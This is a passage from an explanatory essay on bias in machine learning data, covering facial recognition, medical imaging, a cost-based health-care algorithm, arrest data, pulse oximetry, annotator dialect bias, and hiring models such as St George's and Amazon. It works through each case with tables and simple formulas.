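The most extreme ratios may be unreliable because estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and dividing one noisy number by another gives an even noisier result. If visa photographs from some countries more often carry the wrong name, the tests will also count some correct matches as false. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The company has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's images are also not a random sample of those used in practice.

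The National Physical Laboratory also found a wide gap when it tested the facial recognition algorithm that UK police used to search their national database. At one of the lower settings, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running an old version, and that its maker says later versions have much less bias. The Home Office says it has bought a different algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

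How much of this comes from under-representation is unsettled. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a shortage of a group in the training images as one possible cause of false-positive gaps, which appear even in excellent photographs. The Federation describes an extreme case of how this could happen. If the training images included only one Black person, the system would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another. Western algorithms have done better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces, which also supports this explanation.

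But the Federation says research conflicts on how much unbalanced data matters. Even when groups are equal in number, their data can differ in other ways. The training set BUPT-Balancedface has the same number of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame.

### Changing only the mix of patients

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) altered the training data of models that diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, which nobody outside the companies could do with those commercial systems. They used two public collections, one with 112,120 images and 14 labelled conditions, the other with 224,316 images. They trained models on sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the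 images, and tested each model on men and women separately.

They kept the size of the training sets constant and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the total amount of data nor a difference in recorded illness could explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and confirmed the pattern with three types of neural network. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it.

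Models trained on one sex alone did consistently worse on the other. When a sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, the average AUC across diseases for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. When it supplied half, the AUC was not significantly different from that of a model trained entirely on that sex. Replacing half of the women's X-rays with men's therefore did not measurably worsen performance for women, but replacing three quarters did. This is roughly what we would expect if each additional image improves performance less than the one before, though the model may also have learned something useful from the other sex's images.

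This is much stronger evidence than the audits offer that imbalance can cause harm, but it doesn't show that imbalance did so in these collections. Images from men made up 56.5% of the first collection and about 60% of the second, well below the 75% at which the researchers found a loss.

### When absence depends on the outcome

Larrazabal and colleagues chose how many sick men and women to include, but in ordinary records, being sick often affects whether a person appears at all. Suppose an infection has reached 10% of the people in each of two districts. Everyone in district A gets tested. District B is far from the clinic, so only half of its infected people and a tenth of its uninfected people travel there for a test.

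| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Infected people in the records | 100 | 50 |
| Uninfected people in the records | 900 | 90 |
| Share infected, according to the records | 10% | 36% |

Every test result is correct, but a model trained on these records will learn that the infection is more than three times as common in district B. The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the share of infected people who enter the records and b is the share of uninfected people who do, then

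learned odds = (a / b) × true odds

For district B, a / b is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. Suppose a patient's symptoms imply a 20% chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 4. The model gives the right answer in district A, but in district B it multiplies the odds by 5, making them 5 to 4, or a 56% chance. A health office that isolates everyone above 50% would therefore isolate this patient in district B but not in district A. The number of records does not appear in the formula, so having ten times as many would not change the error.

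The formula assumes that attendance depends only on district and infection. If people came in purely because of something in the model's inputs, such as a fever, the distortion would disappear, because infected and uninfected people with the same fever would be equally likely to be in the data. The model also needs an address, or something correlated with it, to distinguish the districts. Otherwise it blends the two and overestimates the risk in both.

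When sick people are missing from the training data, the error goes in the opposite direction. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment with photoacoustic tomography, a scanning method that combines laser light and ultrasound. The researchers trained models to detect a disease from four mixes of patients. The disease was equally common in men and women in the first mix, twice as common in men in the second, and five times as common in men in the third, while the fourth included no sick women. They attribute the resulting sex bias to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that happens to accompany the right answer, here the patient's sex. The test pool had only 40 cases, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

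The two forms call for different additions to the data, and Suresh and Guttag's story about the researcher who added records of women's heart attacks is ambiguous about which form she faced. If the hospital's records had left out women's heart attacks in particular, she added the right records. But suppose the records held too few women overall. They included 400 women, of whom 80 were having a heart attack, and this 20% was the true proportion. Adding 400 more women, all with heart attacks, would raise the share to 60%. The model would miss fewer heart attacks in women, as she hoped, but it would also start to predict them in women who were not having one.

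## What goes wrong when a record stands in for the thing that matters?

The heart-attack researcher's remedy relied on the hospital's diagnoses, whichever women's records she added. If the hospital's doctors mistook some women's heart attacks for indigestion, the records list those women as not having had one, and a model trained on the records learns to miss the same cases. More records from the same doctors would contain the same mistakes. This is measurement bias, a poor match between the records and what they stand for.

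Suresh and Guttag describe three ways measurement bias can arise. First, a proxy may oversimplify what it stands for. A college that wants to predict which applicants will succeed may use grades as its label because it has them on file, although some students succeed in ways that grades don't capture. Second, the method of measurement may differ between groups. A factory that judges work by counting errors will record more of them at a site it inspects daily than at one it inspects weekly, even if the workers are equally careful. Third, the same method may be less accurate for one group, as when doctors judge pain less well in women and so miss more of their illnesses.

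### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Every record contains some mistakes, and many of them do little harm. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of measuring someone's height repeatedly with a ruler. If the readings are too high as often as they are too low, their average approaches the true height. If each reading is typically off by 1 cm, the average of 100 readings will typically be off by only 0.1 cm, because the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

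Research that Jacobs and Wallach cited found that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but that men do so more often and by more. Suppose men add 2 cm on average and women add 1 cm. Even the average for a million men will be 2 cm too high, and the gap between men's and women's average heights will look 1 cm wider than it is.

The same applies to yes-or-no labels, with a small complication. Among applicants with a certain kind of résumé, let p be the share who are truly suitable. If raters accidentally give the wrong label 10% of the time, whoever the applicant is, they will record a share of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) as suitable. If they instead make no accidental errors but miss one suitable woman in three, they will record 2p/3 of the women as suitable.

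| Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable, with 10% accidental errors | Women recorded as suitable, if raters miss one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 66% | 47% |

The accidental errors pull every figure towards 50% but leave the order unchanged. With enough data, a model will still rank the applicants correctly, and a team that knows the error rate can calculate the true shares. The errors in the last column are more harmful. There, women with a 70% chance of being suitable score lower than men with a 50% chance. As in the hiring story, more data will only bring the model closer to the wrong figures.

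As with the two clinic districts, the model can single out women only if its inputs include gender or something correlated with it, so some people propose removing such features.

Random errors in a feature are hard to correct with more data. A patient may have only one blood pressure reading today, and a million readings from other people won't make it more accurate. If the instrument is less precise for one group, the model will make more mistakes about that group, even when the measurement errors average to zero.

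*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that learn to outline a tumour or skin lesion from outlines drawn by people. Citing earlier research, it describes these models as robust to random mistakes in the training outlines but sensitive to even modest systematic error, such as outlines that are consistently too loose on darker skin.

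### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

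Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software this closely. The researchers had the product's inputs, scores and label, along with the medical records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

The software's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the total cost of the patient's care in the current year. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

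If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

The explanation was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and their care cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients.

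All of these patients had insurance, but a poor patient may still lack transport to the clinic or be unable to take time off work. Distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them may also matter. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

### Why a perfect prediction can rank patients wrongly

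Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. Alice and Diane have the same four illnesses, but Diane lives far from the clinic and gets less care.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Cost of care next year | Offered a place, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Robert | 3 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Diane | 4 | $10,200 | No |

A model that predicts these costs to the dollar will give Diane's place to Robert, who is healthier. Improving the model's predictions cannot help her, because they are already exact.

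Ordinary validation will not reveal the problem either. A developer predicts labels for patients set aside for testing and compares them with the recorded labels. Here they match exactly for every patient, and therefore for every racial group. The test compares the model's output with Y′, the recorded cost, but the problem is in t, which substituted cost for need.

The real software passed this kind of test fairly well. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found little sign of bias. The Society of Actuaries had used cost to measure accuracy when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms.

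### What happened with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated how many Black patients the hospital was overlooking. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. Under this ideal selection, which no actual model had made, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

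They then trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method, again leaving out race and changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
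| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the model predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, and the model identified more of the illness and less of the spending. The share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which a model can only predict. Illness counts are also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file and may look healthier than she is.

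The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within those same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%.

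Cost was the wrong label because the hospital used the scores to find people with complex health needs. These programmes also exist partly to save money, so one could argue that the software did what its makers intended. If saving money were the only aim, cost would be the right label, and the racial gap would be historical bias, an accurate record of unequal access to care. The same figures can therefore be a sound measurement or a biased one, depending on what an institution uses them for.

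### Checking whether a measure means what people think it means

Jacobs and Wallach recommend that AI developers adopt the methods social scientists have long used to measure things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence or social class. The first check is for *reliability*, which means that a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. One American system rated teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

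Unreliable measurement can also cost people money. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system counted income over a month starting from the date of a person's claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and get a smaller benefit. The developers could have found the fault by checking whether a different starting date changed the result.

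*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without being valid. For example, a hospital's accounts can give the same cost every time and still be a poor guide to health. *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, a 2025 paper on language models that grade other systems' output, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

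Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, several of which would have raised doubts about the health-care scores. *Content validity* means that a measure captures what matters and leaves out what doesn't, but cost reflects access to care as well as illness. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure doesn't pick up unrelated things. Black Americans' health is much worse on average, so a selected group that was only 18% Black should have looked suspicious. *Predictive validity* means that the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it, but patients with the same expected costs differed in health.

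Another aspect, *convergent validity*, requires a measure to agree with other measures of the same construct. This check can mislead if the other measures share the same fault. Two scores that predict cost will probably agree closely, but neither will show that Diane needs help.

### Arrest in place of crime

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the same behaviour is more likely to lead to an arrest there. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a difference in how reoffending is measured between communities.

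In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) say there is ample evidence that Black offenders are more likely than White offenders to be arrested for drug and traffic offences. They found a different pattern in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for rape (27% against 25%).

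Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less.

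Suppose 30% of the people released in each group commit one further simple assault. At the recorded arrest rates of 57% and 43%, about 17% of the White group and 13% of the Black group would be arrested, and a model trained on arrests would underestimate the Black group's risk. For drug offences, the error would probably go the other way. These figures cover only crimes known to the police, and some police forces may have left out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, but they show that knowing arrest data are biased is not enough to know the direction of the bias.

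The direction of the bias matters in debates over how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a fairer model may look less accurate while predicting actual crime better. That is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures based on arrests. But their further argument that fairness constraints correct the distortion depends on arrests overstating Black defendants' risk, and in the 16 states, arrests for assault and robbery seem to have understated it.

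Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that reliable figures exist only for arrests, not for who commits crimes. Victim surveys offer a partial check for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of offenders, as described by victims, roughly matched that of the people arrested.

### Blood oxygen and skin colour

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can miss dangerously low oxygen in people with darker skin. If a patient's true oxygen level is 88% but the oximeter reads 91%, a model that raises an alarm below 90% will not raise one.

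Here the fault is in r, the measurement of a feature, and a model can sometimes compensate for it. If the label correctly records which patients later became seriously ill, and the data include enough people with darker skin and some indication of skin colour, the model can learn that a reading of 91% is more worrying for them than for other patients. If the label itself is faulty, the model has no correct answers to learn this adjustment from.

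Oximeters can also distort labels. Doctors often use them to judge the severity of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham that compared oximeter readings with measurements of airflow. Oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. A model trained to predict severity from such scores would learn to underestimate it in Black patients.

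Regulators have been slow to act. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations for testing and labelling oximeters, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), partly because of concerns about skin pigment. The recommendations were still a nonbinding draft in April 2026. The FDA expects some existing devices to meet the new criteria without major changes, and intends to review new labels within 30 days if the maker has evidence of comparable performance across skin tones. The draft does not cover general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

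Experience with voluntary advice is not encouraging. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries the agency publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Summaries may omit tests that makers carried out, so this is an imperfect measure of testing. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports a commentary by doctors who welcomed the 2025 draft but warned of unintended harm unless the FDA refines it. They noted that the first reports of the problem were nearly 40 years old.

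### Annotators and dialect

Many labels are people's opinions, such as managers' ratings of staff or the judgements of annotators, whom developers pay to label examples. Companies use annotators' labels to train software that finds offensive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that, in several widely used datasets, annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as toxic if it contained features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American.

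In an experiment, the researchers also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. These annotators were significantly less likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. The words were the same, so the label depended partly on what the annotator knew about the speaker. The new labels weren't necessarily right, since some annotators may have become reluctant to criticise a Black speaker. People also disagree about what "offensive" means, and the answer may depend on who is reading.

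Choosing annotators who know the community can help. Suresh and Guttag describe a project in which researchers hired local people to interpret tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Some phrases that might have sounded aggressive elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper.

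## What does a model learn from past hiring records?

An employer's records of past applicants also consist largely of people's opinions, but they cover only people who trained for the job, heard of the vacancy and applied. A recruiter rates each application, a manager decides whom to hire, and some months later another manager reviews the new employee's work. Few applicants reach that review. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses the records of a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis between January 2016 and April 2019. The company interviewed 5.4% of the applicants, made offers to 1.1% and hired 0.6%. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years, only 296 had a performance rating.

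Groups can fare differently at every one of these steps, but a model trained on the file gets only the end result.

### One file, three possible histories

Suppose a company hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on its managers' ratings of past applicants. The managers rated 400 of 1,000 men suitable (40%) and 60 of 240 women (25%). If nothing in the résumés except the applicant's sex helps predict the rating, the model will score every man 0.40 and every woman 0.25. If the company interviews applicants in order of score, it will see all the men before any of the women.

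Assume that the men's ratings are right. At least three histories could have produced the women's figures.

- **Exclusion from training.** The women's ratings are right too, and only 60 of the 240 can do the job. Many of the others wanted to take the local college's laboratory course, but the college turned them away. This is historical bias.
- **Missing files.** In fact 300 women applied and 120 of them were suitable, the same 40% as among the men. Half of the suitable women withdrew after visiting the laboratory and hearing how the staff talked about women, and the company deletes the files of people who withdraw. That leaves 60 suitable women and all 180 unsuitable ones. This is representation bias.
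- **Unfair ratings.** All 240 files are there and 96 of the women are suitable, again 40%, but the managers marked 36 of them down. This is measurement bias, in the label.

The file is the same in each case, but repairing it has different effects. The table gives the share of women who count as suitable after each change to the data.

| | True share | Twice as many records from the same process | Missing files recovered | Independent raters assess everyone again | Each woman rated suitable counts twice |
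|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Missing files | 40% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Unfair ratings | 40% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the number of records gives 120 suitable women out of 480, which is still 25%, because the college, the laboratory staff and the managers all act as they did before. Recovering deleted files helps only if some were deleted, and getting a second opinion helps only if the first was wrong. If the college excluded women, neither repair helps, because the records are already correct.

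The last column shows a simple form of *reweighting*, in which a developer makes some records count more than others during training. Counting the 60 women twice raises their share from 60 out of 240 (25%) to 120 out of 300 (40%). If files are missing or ratings are unfair, 40% is the true rate. If the college excluded women, the true rate is 25%, and the company can't defend 40% as an estimate of who can do the job today. It might still choose 40% as a matter of policy, perhaps because it is willing to train recruits itself. Suresh and Guttag's suggestion of uneven sampling to counter historical bias involves this kind of choice.

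Reweighting also restores the overall rate without identifying which women the managers misjudged. Suppose that 90 of the 240 women had taken a career break, that 36 of those 90 were suitable, and that the managers wrongly marked exactly those 36 as unsuitable. Among the other 150 women, 60 were suitable and the managers marked them correctly. The true rate is 40% in both groups, but the recorded rate is 0 out of 90 for women with a break and 60 out of 150 for the rest. Counting the 60 twice leaves the first rate at zero and raises the second to 120 out of 210, or 57%. The overall rate is now the correct 40%, but a model that uses career breaks as an input will score women with a break too low and the others too high.

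Missing files are easier to make up for. If the company lost a random half of the suitable women's files, each remaining file can represent a similar one that was lost.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

About 2,000 people a year applied to St George's, a medical school in London, for some 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of sorting. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Franglen analysed how the school's selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. The school hoped the program would save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

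The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program then reduced the chances of women and of people with non-European names, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely for this reason. That is roughly one lost interview for every eight the school held, and it interviewed about a quarter of its applicants.

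Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in November 1986 while an administrator was using it. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the administrator to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, and the administrator told him that the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not.

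Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. That month, the government told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). Collier wrote his account 34 years after the event, but it agrees with the editorial on the main points.

Franglen tuned the program by hand, a step machine learning would now automate, but the result was the same as in the invented company with unfair ratings. The selectors' gradings were a proxy for an applicant's suitability, so the high correlation measured how closely the program reproduced those gradings, including their prejudice. According to the editorial, the program added no new bias. But it made the existing bias easier to demonstrate, because someone could run the same applicant through it twice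 with only the sex and race changed, which would have been impossible with a human panel.

Counting the students would not have exposed the problem. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but according to the editorial this was more worrying than reassuring. Nobody knew what share of applicants came from ethnic minorities, so it was impossible to judge from these percentages how fairly either school had treated those applicants.

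After the inquiry, the school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. It could not have identified those three by reweighting the old gradings.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model comes from a single news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), for which five people familiar with the project spoke to Reuters anonymously. A team at Amazon began building programs to review résumés in 2014, and some of the five said that candidates got between one and five stars. A group in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years.

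By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the system did not rate men and women alike for software jobs and other technical posts. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards those terms, but could not be sure that this would stop them from discriminating in other ways.

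Dastin's sources said that, besides being biased, the system often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and that executives lost hope for the project. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Later retellings tend to leave out the poor recommendations. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, for example, gives the risk of further discrimination as Amazon's reason for abandoning "its use of the tool".

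Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts can be true if looking at a ranking does not count as evaluating a candidate. Dastin reports no case of a woman who missed out on a job because of the tool, so the episode is better evidence of what such a model can learn than of harm to applicants.

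### Why writers classify Amazon differently

Most commentary on the Amazon case blames the company's past hiring. Weerts's course text *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the case to show how a model learns the pattern of a company that has hired more men. Privacy International presents it as an example of AI entrenching existing human biases. Writers often call this kind of problem historical bias, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020) applies the term to an invented example about selecting candidates. Suresh and Guttag, however, treat ratings of job candidates as a source of measurement bias.

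Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "historical". In everyday speech, the word covers any bias from the past, including an unfair rating that a manager gave in 2009. The framework instead classifies such a rating as a faulty record.

The remaining disagreement is about facts, and the public information does not settle it. Dastin does not report which label the models were trained to predict. If they learned from recruiters' decisions, and recruiters undervalued women, the bias came from measurement. If the women who applied had less of the relevant experience because the industry had kept them out, the bias was historical, even if recruiters judged every applicant fairly.

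The shortage of women's résumés could also have caused harm, though a male majority does not by itself make a model favor men. Suppose the managers in the invented company had correctly rated 96 of the 240 women as suitable. Men would still outnumber women in the file by more than four to one, but the model would learn a suitability rate of 40% for both men and women.

The result would be different if the program never saw the rejected applicants. The file would then hold 400 successful men and 96 successful women, and a program that rewards résumés for resembling those of past hires would mark down "women's" as an unusual word, even though women had succeeded exactly as often as men. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, seems to have this design in mind in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, which argues that a tool that looks for résumés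 like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. The argument is sound for such a tool, but a model that learns from both acceptances and rejections need not behave that way.

### A missing qualification can produce the same penalty

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another explanation of the Amazon case, one that could hold even if every past decision was fair. A model may penalise a word such as "women's" because its data omit a qualification that matters for the job and that fewer women have.

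The invented company's file can illustrate this. Suppose all the ratings are correct, and what really matters is a certificate in laboratory work.

| | Suitable, with the certificate | Suitable, without it | Suitable overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 375 of 750 (50%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Women | 45 of 90 (50%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |

Men and women with the same qualification are equally likely to be suitable, so an applicant's gender doesn't improve a model's predictions if the data show who has the certificate. If the company never recorded the certificate, gender becomes the best available predictor of who has it. A woman who has the certificate then scores 0.25 when she should score 0.50, while a man who lacks it scores 0.40 when he should score 0.10.

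Isley and colleagues define a model's bias as the average difference between its scores for a male and a female version of the same application, which is Collier's test repeated over many applicants. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, they show that

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

Here s is the average change in a feature when the female version of an application becomes the male one, and α is the weight the model gives to that feature. A word such as "women's" contributes to the bias only if it has a nonzero weight, which can result from prejudiced ratings or from a missing certificate.

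They also work out how much prejudiced labels add. If the error in the labels depends only on gender, then

bias = bias with correct labels + (average error for men − average error for women) × g

where g is how much more likely an application is to come from a man, judging by the model's inputs, in its male version than in its female version. In the unfair-ratings history, the managers lowered 36 of 240 women's ratings from 1 to 0, so the average error is −0.15 for women and zero for men. If the résumés reveal gender perfectly, g is 1. The labels then add a bias of 0.15, which is the whole difference between the scores of 0.40 and 0.25. If the résumés contained no clue to gender, g would be zero and the prejudice would not show up in this test at all.

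With the missing certificate, the labels are correct and the second term is zero, but the first term is 0.15. Swapping the gender on an application changes the score by 15 points either way, so the swap can reveal a penalty but not its cause. At St George's, the conclusion that the selectors had discriminated rests on both the Commission's inquiry and Collier's test. There has been no comparable public inquiry into Amazon.

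Isley and colleagues did not have Amazon's data, so they show only that a missing feature could have caused the penalty. This possibility is realistic, since they found a similar effect against men in an experiment with real university applications.

Recording the certificate would help the 90 women who have it, but it would not make the outcomes equal, because three quarters of the men have it, compared with three eighths of the women. If the college caused that difference, historical bias would remain after the company corrected its records. The certificate's absence from the records is best described as measurement bias in the features, because Suresh and Guttag's definition includes the choice of what to record. The penalty on one word can therefore come from both historical and measurement bias.

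### Performance is visible only for people who got the job

An employer that distrusts its managers' ratings might instead train a model on how well people did the job, but it knows this only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Lenders have it too, because they can observe repayment only for the loans they made.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that prejudice in choosing people can produce the opposite bias in a model trained on the results. They develop the argument for police searches and extend it to hiring.

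Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical résumés. The managers who interview them form impressions that help predict performance, but nobody records them. The figures are the same for men and women.

| Impression at interview | Applicants | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 18 |
| Fair | 30 | 18 |
| Weak | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The managers hire every man who makes a strong or fair impression, but only the women who make a strong one. What a model learns from these decisions depends on the label and on whose records the developer includes.

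| What the model learns to predict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the managers hired the applicant | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Whether the applicant did well, if everyone rejected counts as a failure | 36 of 100 (36%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Whether the applicant did well, among those hired | 36 of 50 (72%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The true figure is 46% for both. A model that predicts the managers' decisions reproduces their prejudice, and so does one that treats rejected applicants as failures. A model trained on the performance of the people they hired favours women, because they hired only the most impressive women. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. In their model, the higher the standard that managers set for a group, the more the algorithm favours it.

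A manager's unfair rejection of a suitable woman introduces measurement bias if the model's label is "hired", because the label wrongly records her as unsuitable. If the label is later job performance, the rejection introduces representation bias instead, because she has no performance record and is missing from the sample.

For bias reversal to occur, the managers must know something useful that is not in the data, and they must express their prejudice by holding one group to a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth say that other forms of discrimination, such as judging one group less accurately, may give different results. They also assume that performance is measured fairly. If the same managers write the performance reviews and mark women down there too, the women's 90% will shrink or disappear. The theory also assumes unlimited data, but a company that hires few women will have little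 evidence about them.

### Interviewing people to find out

Li and colleagues tested one of these conditions. At the company they studied, recruiters chose whom to interview from online applications, without meeting the applicants, who were assigned to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful knowledge beyond what the data contained, the few applicants a strict recruiter selected should have done better at interview than the many a lenient one selected. They did no better, so bias reversal seems unlikely at this stage of the company's hiring.

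The researchers' main purpose was to compare the recruiters with two algorithms. One was a standard model, which they trained on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It estimated how likely an applicant was to receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The other made the same estimate but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

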